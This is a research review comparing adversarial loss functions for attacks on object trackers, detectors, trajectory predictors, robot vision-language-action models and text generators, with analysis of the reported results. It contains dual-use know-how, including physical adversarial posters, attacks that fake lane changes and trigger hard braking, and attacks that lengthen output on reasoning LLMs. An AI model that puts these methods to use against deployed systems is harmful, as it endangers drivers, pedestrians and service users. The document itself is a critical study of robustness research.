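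Even with that correction, each area loss has a gradient only when the tracker's box is already wrong in the desired direction. The attack can still start because it averages over many scenes, and the boxes are too small in some and too large in others. But the two losses may start with gradients from different numbers of scenes. If 14 of 20 boxes were too small before the attack, the shrink loss would get a gradient from 14 scenes and the corrected grow loss from six. The paper doesn't report how the areas were distributed, so this imbalance could explain part of the difference between the two losses. Using $A(p)$ and $-A(p)$ as the losses would have avoided the problem.

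### Making and testing the posters

The attack assumed white-box access to GOTURN and used scenes from a simulator. The posters were 2.6 metres wide and 2 metres high in three outdoor settings, and half that size in an indoor café. The objects to track were three simulated people and two humanoid robots. Most of the posters didn't have to resemble a particular picture, so the attack could set their pixels to any values.

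In each of 1,000 rounds, the attack drew 20 scenes with random lighting and random positions for the camera, person and poster. Each scene had two frames, which the attack cropped around the person's true previous position. It then computed the loss on the predicted box and the gradient of that loss with respect to the poster's pixels. It averaged the gradients and changed every pixel by a fixed step according to the sign of the average. Averaging over random scenes, called Expectation Over Transformation, makes the poster work from many viewpoints.

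Wiyatno and Xu repeated the attack ten times for each loss from different random starts, with the same number of rounds and scenes for every loss. To evaluate a poster, they ran the tracker on 20 random sequences in which the person crossed in front of the poster, and on the same sequences with an ordinary poster. They searched for good attack settings beforehand, but they don't say which loss they used for the search. If it was the non-targeted baseline, the settings may have suited that loss better than the others.

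Separate runs varied the scenes instead of the loss. Using fewer backgrounds, people or lighting conditions made little difference, but a wider range of lighting slowed the attack considerably. Halving the poster's size made the attack fail. Keeping the person at the centre of the poster made the attack faster and stronger, probably because the surrounding parts of the poster then had a consistent effect across scenes. The strength figures therefore depend on the physical arrangement as well as the loss.

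### Which losses worked

The shrink loss was the fastest and ended with the highest strength of the six. The three targeted losses and the grow loss were slower and ended weaker than the non-targeted loss. The paper shows the ten-run averages only as curves, but it gives a number for the strength of one sample poster for each loss.

| Loss | Strength of the sample poster |
|---|---|
| Guided, shrink | 0.53 |
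| Non-targeted | 0.50 |
| Targeted, stay-put | 0.38 |
| Targeted, fill | 0.37 |
| Guided, grow | 0.34 |
| Targeted, corner | 0.33 |

Only the first two are above 0.4, the level at which the tracker consistently lost the person. The gap of 0.03 between them is small, and one poster per loss is too few to tell whether it is typical. The curves are better evidence for the order because they average ten runs, but their values aren't tabulated, so a reader can't calculate how large the shrink loss's lead was or how much the runs varied. The gap between these two losses and the other four is much wider.

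Wiyatno and Xu explain the weaker results by saying that targeted and guided losses constrain the output more strictly and so need more rounds. This is plausible for the targeted losses, which fix all four coordinates, but it doesn't explain the result for the grow loss, which constrains only the area, as the shrink loss does. These two losses push the area in opposite directions, so the direction in which an attack pushes an attribute must matter at least as much as how many outputs the loss accepts.

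One guided loss ranked at the top and the other near the bottom, so the experiment can't show that guided losses are better as a family. The paper concludes that they work well "when well-engineered", but it identifies the well-engineered one by its result. The comparison also lacks a targeted loss that aims for a small box near the person. The corner loss aims for a small box, but in a particular corner, which may be hard to achieve when the poster isn't visible there. If a targeted loss with a small central box had matched the shrink loss, the advantage would have come from shrinking the box and not from leaving its position open.

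### The hybrid that beat both its parts

Adding the non-targeted loss to most of the others with equal weights made no significant difference. The exception was the stay-put loss, where the combination was stronger than either loss alone, although the two seem to have nearly opposite effects. The non-targeted loss pushes the box away from the true position, while the stay-put loss pulls it towards the previous position, which is usually close to the true one.

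The formulas show what the combination does to a single edge. Suppose the person's left edge was at 0.25 and is now at 0.30.

| Predicted edge | Non-targeted | Stay-put | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both terms push the edge back towards the old position when it lies between the old and new positions, and they cancel everywhere else. The sum is therefore lowest for any edge that lags at least one frame behind the person, whereas the stay-put loss alone is lowest only at the exact old position. Wiyatno and Xu suggest that the hybrid may help because it widens the range of acceptable failures, and this calculation supports that explanation. The hybrid also stops pushing edges that already lag far enough.

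The same cancellation can also remove the gradient where the attack hasn't succeeded, as it does for an edge predicted at 0.35, ahead of the person. An edge that hasn't moved contributes no gradient, wherever the tracker predicts it. The random movements of the camera and the person probably kept this from stopping the attack. On footage of a nearly stationary person, an equal-weight version of this hybrid would have little gradient.

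### Striped patches and wavy patterns

The losses produced two kinds of poster. Some losses always led to a dark striped patch, and the tracker's box moved onto the patch and stayed there. In one run, the stripes began to appear after about 400 rounds, and other colourful patterns then formed around them. The grow and fill losses instead produced posters with a fairly uniform pattern and no such patch. The one examined closely, a wavy pattern from the grow loss, enlarged the tracker's box wherever the search area fell on the poster.

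A simplified calculation shows why a small box does more lasting damage than a large one. Suppose one poster makes each new box 0.7 times as wide and high as the last, another makes it 1.4 times, and the boxes stay centred on a person who isn't moving. The last row gives the distance, in body widths, that the person would have to move to be completely outside the next search area. Before the attack, that distance is 1.5 widths.

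| | Sides × 0.7 per frame | Sides × 1.4 per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap after one frame | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Overlap after two frames | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Overlap after three frames | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Side of the next search area, relative to the original | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Distance needed to leave it | 0.84 widths | 3.2 widths |

The overlap is nearly the same for both posters in every frame, but the search areas are very different. After three frames of shrinking, the search area covers less than half of the person. The person can leave it with a short step, and the tracker cannot find them again. After three frames of growth, the whole person is still inside the search area and takes up about 18% of its width, so the tracker can recover, as it did with the grow loss.

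Real boxes don't shrink or grow by a constant factor, and the edges of the frame limit the size of the search area. Still, the calculation points to a mismatch in the experiment. The attack computed every loss on a single prediction, starting from the person's true position, while the evaluation let errors build up over a sequence. The shrink loss doesn't reward a poster for making the next search area too small. That benefit comes from how GOTURN crops its frames, and the attack might not get it against a tracker that searched a fixed area or the whole frame.

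The stay-put loss also depends on error building up over many frames. If the person moves a tenth of a body width per frame and the box doesn't move, the overlap is still 0.82 after one frame, but it falls to 0.33 after five and to zero after ten. After 15 frames, the person has left the search area. This failure would look trivial in a test that scored only single frames.

### Posters tried on other trackers

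The main comparison used a GOTURN network trained only on simulated video. The researchers also trained one on simulated and real video together, and another on simulated video first and then real video. They used three of the losses to make posters for each of the three networks, then tested every poster on all three networks. The table shows averages of the strengths they report.

| Loss | On the network it was made for | On the other two networks | Range on the other two |
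|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Targeted, stay-put | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Guided, grow | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.37 |

The non-targeted posters transferred most reliably. One grow poster had no effect on a second network, although the paper's text and figure disagree about which network it was made for. These tests are mild because the three networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The transfer results don't include the shrink loss, which performed best in the main comparison, so its posters may or may not transfer as well as the non-targeted ones.

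The same results also raise doubts about the ranking of the losses. On the network trained with mixed video, the grow loss reached 0.46, almost as high as the non-targeted loss's 0.48. On the simulation-only network, the stay-put loss reached 0.58, although its sample poster in the main comparison had a strength of only 0.38. The corresponding figures for the non-targeted and grow losses differ by only 0.01 between the two experiments. The stay-put loss may vary a lot from run to run, or the conditions may have differed in a way that affected it more than the others. Either way, a tester shouldn't rank losses from a single poster or assume that the order on one network holds for another.

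Smaller versions of the tracker were harder to fool. The researchers made non-targeted posters directly for three of them, each trained a different way, and reached strengths of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.21. The tracker usually recovers from an attack with a strength of about 0.2. These results don't show which loss would work best on a classification-based tracker such as SiamRPN++, which differs more from GOTURN than the smaller versions do.

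### When the poster has to resemble a picture

Wiyatno and Xu also made posters that imitate an existing picture, by adding a penalty for the Euclidean distance between the poster and the picture. With this penalty, the guided loss no longer had an advantage. At a given distance from the original picture, it generally did best early in the run but fell behind the non-targeted loss later. The supporting plots compare the shrink, corner and non-targeted losses on a picture of dogs and one of a robot, after 500 and 1,000 rounds.

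A tester who stopped at 500 rounds could therefore choose a different loss from one who stopped at 1,000. The researchers don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the shrink loss quickly finds a pattern that makes the box smaller, but the non-targeted loss, which can use any kind of error, has more ways to improve when the penalty rules out large changes to the picture. Two pictures are too few to show how general the reversal is.

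The choice of picture mattered too. The samples below are from the same part of the study.

| Picture | Loss | Strength | Distance from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Non-targeted | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Dogs | Non-targeted | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Waves | Non-targeted | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Waves | Non-targeted and grow | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Turtle | Non-targeted and grow | 0.38 | 0.25 |

With the waves, the non-targeted loss failed completely and the hybrid succeeded. The paper attributes this to pairing the right loss with the right picture, but the successful poster is also twice as far from the original, which may have helped. If the hybrid added a second adversarial term without changing the penalty's weight, the penalty counted for relatively less. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to lower the penalty's weight for the non-targeted loss until its poster was as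 far from the original as the hybrid's.

### Trials with a real camera

For the physical trials, the researchers used a 50-inch television indoors to display posters made in simulation, and filmed people walking past with a drone's camera. They used the tracker trained on both simulated and real video, which had not been trained on these people. The drone stayed still in some runs and used the tracker's output to follow the person in others. The researchers divided the footage into clips and labelled them by hand. A strong effect meant the tracker's box jumped to the poster and stayed there even when something briefly blocked the view. A weak effect meant the box sometimes jumped to the poster but tended to return to the person.

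| | Runs | Strong effect | Weak effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary drone | 80 | 57 (71%) | 13 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Drone following the person | 18 | 6 (33%) | 5 (28%) | 7 (39%) |

When the drone was stationary, only the posters with striped patches consistently made the tracker leave the person. A person could regain the box by completely covering the patch, but the box returned to the patch as soon as they moved away. The grow posters disturbed the box while the person was in front of them, and then the box returned to the person. These results match the simulations on which kind of pattern works. However, the counts aren't broken down by loss, so they can't confirm that the shrink loss is better than the non-targeted one.

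The posters did worse against the moving drone. Its momentum often carried the camera along with the person, which brought the person back into the tracker's view after a brief error. Wiyatno and Xu also blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections, which the simulated scenes left out. With only 18 runs, the true rate of strong effects could plausibly be from about 16% to 56%, and the range is wider if several clips came from the same session.

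The stationary results are closer to a best case for the attack. Before each test, the researchers measured the lighting with a colour chart and corrected the camera's images to match, which someone hanging a poster in a public place couldn't do. They report no runs with an ordinary picture on the screen, so we can't tell how often the tracker would have jumped to the television without an adversarial one. They also speculate that the striped patches may resemble the simulated people or robots in the tracker's training data. If so, the posters may have exploited a weakness that a tracker trained only on real video would not have.

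## Guided losses in detection, driving, robotics and text generation

Wiyatno and Xu's shrink loss beat the other losses on the tracker GOTURN, perhaps because GOTURN searches a smaller area after it predicts a smaller box. SiamRPN++, a tracker from 2019, also scales its search area to the last predicted box, so shrinking the box should help attacks on it too. Attacks on detectors, driving systems, robots and text generators use attributes other than box size, such as the direction of an error or the length of a text, but few of these studies test a loss from another family.

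### Shrinking the box on a newer tracker

SiamRPN++ compares an image of the object from the first frame with a search area in each later frame. At every position on a grid, it outputs a score for "object", a score for "background", and four numbers that adjust the location and size of a box. It selects the position with the highest object score. An attack can therefore lower the scores, distort the boxes, or both.

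Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, do both. Their loss uses only the positions where the tracker, on the clean image, gives the object a high probability:

$$L_{\text{cool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \max(f_+ - f_-,\; -5), \qquad L_{\text{shrink}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \left[\max(R_w,\; -5) + \max(R_h,\; -5)\right]$$

Here $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the object and background scores, and $R_w$ and $R_h$ set the box's width and height on a logarithmic scale. The attack minimises both terms, along with a penalty for visible change. The cooling term is non-targeted and the shrinking term is guided, so the combined loss is a hybrid. The floor of −5 keeps the attack from further shrinking a box that is already below 1% of its preset width.

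On OTB100, a set of 100 test videos, adding a new perturbation to every search area cut the tracker's success score, which is roughly its average overlap with the true box, from 0.696 to 0.349. Changing only the first-frame picture cut it to 0.527. Yan and colleagues also ran the attack without the shrinking term. The term made the attack stronger when it changed the search areas but weaker when it changed only the first-frame picture, where they think the extra requirement made training too difficult. They didn't test shrinking alone, and they compared the attack only with kinds of random noise.

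Nakka and Salzmann (2020) ran the missing test in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*. Their attack trains a network to turn the picture from the first frame into a single perturbation, which is added to every search area in the video. They reused the cooling and shrinking terms and added one term that raises the object score at a chosen wrong position, a few grid cells below the true centre, and another that sets the size of the box there. The table shows results on SiamRPN++ with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted centre is within 20 pixels of the true one, and the last column is the main measure for VOT2018, another set of videos. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

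| Terms in the loss | Family | Success | Precision | Expected average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 69.5% | 90.5% | 0.340 |
| Lower the object's score | Non-targeted | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.088 |
| Shrink the box | Guided | 50.6% | 72.6% | 0.128 |
| Raise a chosen position | Targeted | 50.1% | 65.8% | 0.094 |
| Lower the score and shrink | Hybrid | 38.7% | 54.0% | 0.095 |
| Lower the score and raise a chosen position | Hybrid | 19.1% | 23.8% | 0.024 |
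| All four terms | Hybrid | 14.9% | 18.3% | 0.017 |

Among the single terms, shrinking beats the non-targeted loss by 8 points on success and roughly ties with the targeted one, but it is the weakest of the three on the other two measures. The measures disagree because a box with half the true width and height has an overlap of only 0.25 even if its centre is exactly right, so a shrinking attack can sharply reduce the overlap while the tracker still points at the object. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that the terms acting on scores are more effective than those acting on boxes. Their results support this on precision in every comparison, but on success shrinking beats lowering the object's score.

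Combining terms produces the larger gains. Adding the two chosen-position terms to the cooling-shrinking loss lowers tracking success from 38.7% to 14.9%. Without the shrinking and box-size terms, success still falls to 19.1%, so on this tracker, giving the search a specific wrong position mattered more than shrinking the box. The exact position mattered less. Distances of 4 to 8 cells gave similar results, but the attack weakened at 10 because the tracker penalises positions far from the centre.

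The comparison between single terms is uneven if those runs kept the paper's settings, which give the shrinking term ten times the weight of the cooling term against the same penalty for visible change. One result also looks like a misprint. The box-size term alone barely reduced success, leaving it at 65.4%, but is reported to have cut the expected average overlap to 0.024, as low as one of the best combinations.

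Adding the chosen position also strengthened the attack on SiamMask, a related tracker. The cooling-shrinking loss alone cut the tracker's success from 64.7% to 29.4%, and adding the chosen position cut it to 16.0%. Neither attack had any real effect on SiamFC, which has a different design.

### Directions and distances

Nakka and Salzmann also steered the tracker along a path. In one test, the box had to move 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically in every frame. In the other, it had to follow the object's true path at a fixed offset, usually 80 pixels in each direction. For a budget of 16, the table gives the share of frames in which the tracker's centre was close enough to the attacker's path, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

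| Videos | Constant direction | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| VOT2018 | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| UAV123 | 45.2% | 39.9% |
| VOT2018-LT (long videos) | 35.3% | About 25% |

(The paper's text gives 30.9% for the offset test on UAV123, but its four separate results average 39.9%.)

The constant direction is easier on every set, probably because the attack can use one perturbation throughout. The offset path turns whenever the object does, so the attack has to switch among 12 prepared perturbations. The result isn't evidence for guided losses, because both tests prescribe a position for every frame and are therefore targeted. A guided version would count any movement to the lower right, at any speed, as a success.

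*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) contains the reverse case, a loss with a guided aim that is called "untargeted". This loss, for SiamFC, includes a term that falls as the strongest response outside the centre of the search area moves further from the strongest response inside it. The guided attribute is the distance between the two responses, and the direction is left open. As printed, however, the term depends on which grid cells have the highest scores, and that changes only in jumps, so the term has no useful gradient. Unless the code used a smooth substitute, the gradient must have come from another term, which compares the scores themselves.

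The same paper tests a targeted loss that makes the image's features resemble those of a region on the path the attacker chose. The non-targeted attack lowered average overlap on OTB2015 from 0.53 to 0.15. The paper scores the targeted attack by how often the tracker came within 20 pixels of the attacker's path, so these results don't show which loss is more effective.

### Hiding objects from a detector

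Detectors find every object in an image without being given a first-frame picture to match. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) try to make detectors miss every object. "Controllable" means that the attack can concentrate the perturbation on the objects. It doesn't refer to control over the output, so it doesn't imply a guided loss.

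The loss nevertheless contains guided terms. The first pulls each proposed box towards the label "background". The second pulls the box's width and height towards a multiple of their current values. The third reduces the box's overlap with the true object and pushes their centres apart. Li and colleagues added the terms in that order on two detectors. In the table, accuracy is a standard detection score out of 100. Image change is a distance between the features of clean and altered images, and it rises as the changes become more noticeable.

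| Terms in the loss | Faster R-CNN: accuracy | Image change | Oriented R-CNN: accuracy | Image change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0 | | 83.3 | |
| Background label | 10.2 | 0.618 | 21.6 | 0.104 |
| Label and shape | 4.4 | 1.16 | 10.9 | 0.183 |
| Label, shape and location | 2.4 | 1.20 | 10.5 | 0.184 |

The shape term halves the remaining accuracy on both detectors, but it also nearly doubles the image change. The attack penalizes visible change but sets no fixed limit on it, so some of the gain may come from changing the image more. The location term is better evidence because it barely increases the image change. It helps a good deal on Faster R-CNN but hardly at all on Oriented R-CNN. None of the runs used the shape or location term alone.

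Shrinking boxes worked better than enlarging them on GOTURN, but the study does not show whether the same is true in its own setting, because it tested only one direction on each data set. It shrank boxes to a tenth of their size on everyday photographs and tripled their size on aerial ones, where the objects are small.

The paper's baselines include two versions of PGD with the same budget of 8, one attacking the class scores and the other the box positions. The position attack reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy to 2.4 and Oriented R-CNN's to 10.0, compared with 3.4 and 14.3 for the class-score attack. When Li and colleagues transferred images made on Faster R-CNN to four other detectors, the position attack was stronger on all four, by 11.7 points on one and 0.6 on another. This suggests that the boxes are worth attacking, though the position attack also changed the images more noticeably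 within the same budget.

The comparison with earlier attacks is less useful because those had budgets of 8 or 16. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by running the position attack with smaller budgets. It then produced slightly lower image quality than their own attack and left an accuracy of 8.0, compared with 1.5 for theirs. But the two attacks also choose different boxes to attack and use different search methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the loss alone.

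### Filling the scene with false objects

A detector also fails if it reports objects that aren't there. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, use this failure against systems that detect vehicles in each frame and then link the detections into tracks. Their attack raises

$$L = \frac{\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i \left[\sigma(w_i)\,\sigma(h_i)\right]^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the detector's confidence in box $i$, $p_i$ is the class score, $w_i$ and $h_i$ give the box's size, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss rises when boxes become more confident or smaller. Halving every width and height after the squeeze multiplies the loss by 16, because the area falls to a quarter and the formula squares it.

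Shrinking boxes serves a different purpose in a detector than in a tracker. Detectors normally discard a box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one. Smaller boxes overlap less, so the detector keeps more of them.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in a driving simulator with a budget of 8, taking one gradient step per frame over 300 frames on each of seven maps. With the YOLOv3 detector, four tracking methods scored between 53 and 56 out of 100 on HOTA, which measures how well a tracker detects objects and keeps their identities consistent, but only between 15 and 17 under attack. With YOLOv4, which produced fewer and larger false boxes, they scored between 25 and 27 under attack.

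Another measure, MOTA, fell as low as −772.6%. MOTA is 1 minus the number of errors per true object, where errors are missed objects, false objects and identity switches, so this score means about 8.7 errors per true object. MOTA has no lower limit and counts each false box separately. It therefore makes this kind of attack look far more severe than one that hides objects, since a detector that reports nothing has a MOTA of zero.

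When a single perturbation has to work on every frame, the attribute that the loss rewards only partly matches the failure the attacker wants. The loss rewards confidence in any class, and the false boxes were mostly "birds" for YOLOv3 and "chairs" for YOLOv4, which a driving system that tracks only vehicles can filter out. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a targeted objective, but a set loss over the vehicle classes would be enough, since it doesn't matter whether the false object is a car or a lorry. They did not test any alternative losses.

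### Steering the path through a network

Some drone trackers save computation by skipping parts of the network on easy images. A small gate before each block controls whether it runs. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, attack these gates. For gate $k$, let $g_k$ be its score on the altered image and $\eta_k$ be +1 if the gate was open on the clean image and −1 if it was closed. The main loss is the average of $\eta_k g_k$, so minimising it closes the open gates and opens the closed ones. The loss has no threshold, so it keeps pushing a gate's score after the gate has flipped.

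This looks like a guided loss, but the attribute is inside the model, not in its output. The full attack also has a non-targeted term that flattens the tracker's response map and another that changes its internal features. The table gives results for AVTrack, one of these trackers, on the DTB70 drone videos, with the budget as a percentage of the pixel range.

| Attack | Budget | Precision | Success |
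|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.3 | 65.0 |
| Cooling-shrinking | 3.1% | 71.2 | 47.6 |
| RTAA, an iterative attack on scores and boxes | 3.1% | 19.0 | 12.4 |
| Full gate attack | 2.5% | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| Gate attack without the gate term | 2.5% | 52.7 | 35.9 |

The full attack was stronger than all eight rivals on each of six data sets. Seven of the rivals had a larger budget of 3.1%, and the eighth had the same 2.5%. The last two rows test the loss better because they differ only in the gate term. Removing that term raises success by almost 28 points. Removing the learned noise pattern that feeds the perturbation generator also raises success, by about 20 points, so the attack depends heavily on parts unrelated to the choice of loss. The paper doesn't report the gate term alone.

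Results on a third tracker, LGTrack, support the explanation. LGTrack has gates on only three blocks, and its precision under attack was 47.7, compared with 11.1 for SGLATrack. The paper also argues that LGTrack resisted the attack because it is a stronger tracker, but without an attack LGTrack was less precise than AVTrack on four of the six data sets.

The cooling-shrinking loss did poorly here even though the researchers retrained it on AVTrack. It lowered success by 27% of its original value and precision by only 16%, which fits the pattern Nakka and Salzmann found for shrinking alone. A loss that works well against one tracker design may work poorly against another.

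### Errors of steering and prediction

DeepBillboard used the deviation of the predicted steering angle as its attribute, summed over the frames in which the billboard is visible from a passing car. In road tests, the average steering error reached about 26 degrees. The tests varied the steering model, the scene and the weather, but did not compare families of loss. A comparison might have shown little, because a steering angle is a single number that can be wrong in only two directions, and a guided loss differs from a non-targeted one only by fixing the direction.

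Predicting where other vehicles will go offers more choices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider an attacker who drives near a self-driving car in a way that makes it predict the wrong path. Two of their six objectives are non-targeted: the average distance between the predicted and true positions, and the distance at the last moment. The other four are guided, and measure the average deviation to the left, right, front or rear:

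$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(p_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ the true position, $r_t$ a unit vector in the chosen direction, and $T$ the number of predicted time steps. A prediction that is 3 metres too far forward and 1 metre too far left counts as 3 towards the forward objective, 1 towards the left objective and 3.16 towards the average distance. Only the 1 metre to the left helps to fake a lane change.

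The attack may move each point of the driven path by up to 1 metre, within normal limits on speed and acceleration. The table gives errors in metres for GRIP++, one of three prediction models, on 100 urban scenes. Each row is a separate attack, scored on its own objective.

| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1.97 | 7.14 |
| Final distance | 3.18 | 10.74 |
| Left | −0.01 | 2.65 |
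| Right | 0.01 | 2.38 |
| Front | −0.02 | 4.80 |
| Rear | 0.02 | 5.49 |

The table can't show whether the left objective produces more deviation to the left than the average-distance objective does, which is the main question about guided losses. It does allow a comparison of guided and non-targeted attacks on average distance error. The distance between two points is never less than their separation in one direction, so an attack with an average rear deviation of 5.49 metres must have an average distance error of at least 5.49 metres. The guided attack's error is therefore at least 77% of the non-targeted attack's, and the attacker also chooses the direction.

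Across all the models and data sets, the average error rose by 167%, and 62.2% of attacks caused a deviation of more than half a lane, or 1.85 metres. (The paper also gives 6.31 metres as the average longitudinal deviation on the urban scenes, but no value in its table is above 5.85.) Zhang and colleagues use half a lane as the threshold at which a deviation is likely to affect the car's decisions. In their own case study, an attack on the left objective, limited to half a metre, raised the deviation from 0.18 to only 1.27 metres, yet the car predicted a lane change that wasn't happening and braked at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its normal maximum. A deviation matters if it crosses the car's planned path, so a fixed threshold in metres is only a rough guide.

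Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report a similar gap between prediction error and its consequences in *AdvDO*. Their attack raised general error measures by more than 50% and measures that account for the car's planning by more than 37%. It also made a simulated car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) uses a rightward, a forward and an average-error attack with the same 1-metre limit. As a defence, it trains separate models against each attack. "Semantics-guided" in the title describes the training, so "guided" again doesn't refer to the loss.

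### Robot actions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) attacks them with a printed or digital patch in the robot's view. Two of its losses are non-targeted and increase the discrepancy between the predicted and correct actions. A third is targeted and pulls the action towards a chosen value. The size of the discrepancy is an attribute of the output, so the non-targeted losses are close to guided ones.

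The study reports how often the robot fails its task under both kinds of attack, which makes it better suited to comparing families than most of the driving work. Task failure is also the relevant measure for a robot, because a large error in an action may do no harm if later actions correct it, while a small error during grasping can ruin the task. The study doesn't include a loss that pushes the arm in a general direction, such as upwards, while leaving the exact movement open. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) continues this line of work with universal attacks.

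### Making a model write more

Length is a natural attribute to attack in a model that generates text, because it affects the cost and delay of an answer and many different texts are long enough for the attack to succeed. The number of words can't change smoothly, so attacks use the probability that the model ends the text at each step. If that probability were 0.02 at every step, the average length would be 50 steps. Lowering it to 0.005 would raise the average to 200.

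In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks that increase the energy and time a model uses. With access to gradients, they increased the size of the activations inside the network, because some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, aimed more directly at output length. Their loss delays the end of the text and adds terms that make the model's choices less certain and more varied. On two sets of photographs, the altered images produced texts about eight times as long as the originals did. The paper compared this method with random noise and two earlier attacks on energy and time, but not with a targeted attack, which would have to force every word of one particular long text even though only the length matters.

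Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives such attacks more text to lengthen. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si et al., 2025) combines loss terms that encourage new lines of reasoning with one that delays the end of the output. The reasoning became three to nine times as long while the answers stayed about as good, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the failure.

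Attacks on a language model's safety training have a similar structure, since many different answers would count as a failure.

### Which comparisons exist

The table lists the studies that vary the loss while keeping the victim model the same.

| Study | Losses compared | Same limit on the change | Same final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiyatno and Xu, 2019 | Six losses, from three families, and hybrids | Yes | Yes |
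| Yan and colleagues, 2020 | Cooling, with and without shrinking | Penalty only | Yes |
| Nakka and Salzmann, 2020 | Non-targeted, guided and targeted terms, alone and combined | Yes, but possibly unequal weights | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Two non-targeted and four guided losses | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Three terms, added in turn | Penalty only | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Full attack, with and without the gate term | Yes | Yes |

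Only the two tracker studies from 2019 and 2020 test a guided loss by itself against both a non-targeted and a targeted one. In both, shrinking the box does well on overlap, but in the 2020 study this advantage disappears when the measure is the position of the centre. Most of the later evidence concerns hybrids, and it shows that adding a guided term helped, not that a guided loss given the whole budget would beat another loss.

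These studies leave out several simple tests. Only the work on GOTURN compares shrinking a box with enlarging it on the same data. Zhang and colleagues could have scored each of their attacks on all six measures, which would have shown how much control over direction is lost with a non-targeted loss and how much total error is lost with a guided one. For text, the guided loss should also be compared with a targeted loss that aims at one long answer. Running each loss several times would also help, since the differences between single runs on the tracker posters were sometimes as large as the differences between losses.

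Pooling the existing results wouldn't fill these gaps, partly because papers use the names inconsistently. Nakka and Salzmann call all the combinations in their table untargeted, including the one that aims at a chosen position, because the attack succeeds if the tracker loses the object in any way. Zhang and colleagues describe deviation to one side as the goal of a targeted attack. Li and colleagues call their attack targeted because it aims at the background label, although any missed object counts as a success. A search for "guided" would miss all of these papers and return ones on guided training instead.

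The perturbation limits are just as hard to compare across studies. In the driving simulator, a budget of 8 out of 255 applies to a new perturbation for every frame. Nakka and Salzmann's attack has the same budget but uses a single perturbation for a whole video, which is much harder. Other studies use a penalty instead of a budget, or set the limit in metres.

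## Comparing attacks at equal cost and checking that the loss works

Two losses are comparable only if they are tested on the same model and images, with the same perturbation budget, success criterion and amount of computation. Differences in computation are easy to miss because papers usually report the number of steps, and some steps require far more computation than others.

### Counting the cost

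A PGD step takes one forward pass through the model, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. The number of gradient computations per image is

$$\text{steps} \times \text{targets} \times \text{restarts}$$

Attacking nine target classes for 100 steps each takes 900 steps in total, so a fair comparison would also give the non-targeted loss 900 steps, either as nine random starts of 100 steps or as one run of 900.

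Croce and Hein ran the targeted version of DLR with nine targets, for a total of 900 steps, and the non-targeted version with five restarts, for a total of 500. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, usually by 1 to 4 points. The extra steps could explain some of the smaller gains, but probably not the gaps of 11 to 12 points on three models. On MNIST, the targeted version did worse on six of nine models despite taking more steps.

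The same arithmetic applies to guided losses. To test whether a model can mistake a dog for any of ImageNet's 43 wheeled vehicles, a set loss needs one run of 100 steps, while separate targeted attacks toward each vehicle need 4,300 steps in total. If the targeted attacks find more errors, the tester should give the set loss 43 restarts before concluding that it is weaker. A hybrid loss usually needs no more compute per step than one of its parts, since the attack adds the terms before a single backward pass. It needs more if the terms use different images, as in the attack that fools some classes and spares others.

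Some attacks need more than one backward pass per step. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) points out that attacks such as DeepFool use the full Jacobian, a table of how fast every class score changes with every input value. Computing it takes about one backward pass per class, so a single step could take ten passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Attacking randomised defences also takes more computation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step against these defences, so a 100-step attack needs 2,000 gradient computations.

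A black-box attack is measured in queries, each of which takes only a forward pass. If forward and backward passes took equally long, 5,000 queries would take as much time as 2,500 gradient steps. A tester should still report queries separately, because a real attacker may have plenty of computing time but a limited number of queries.

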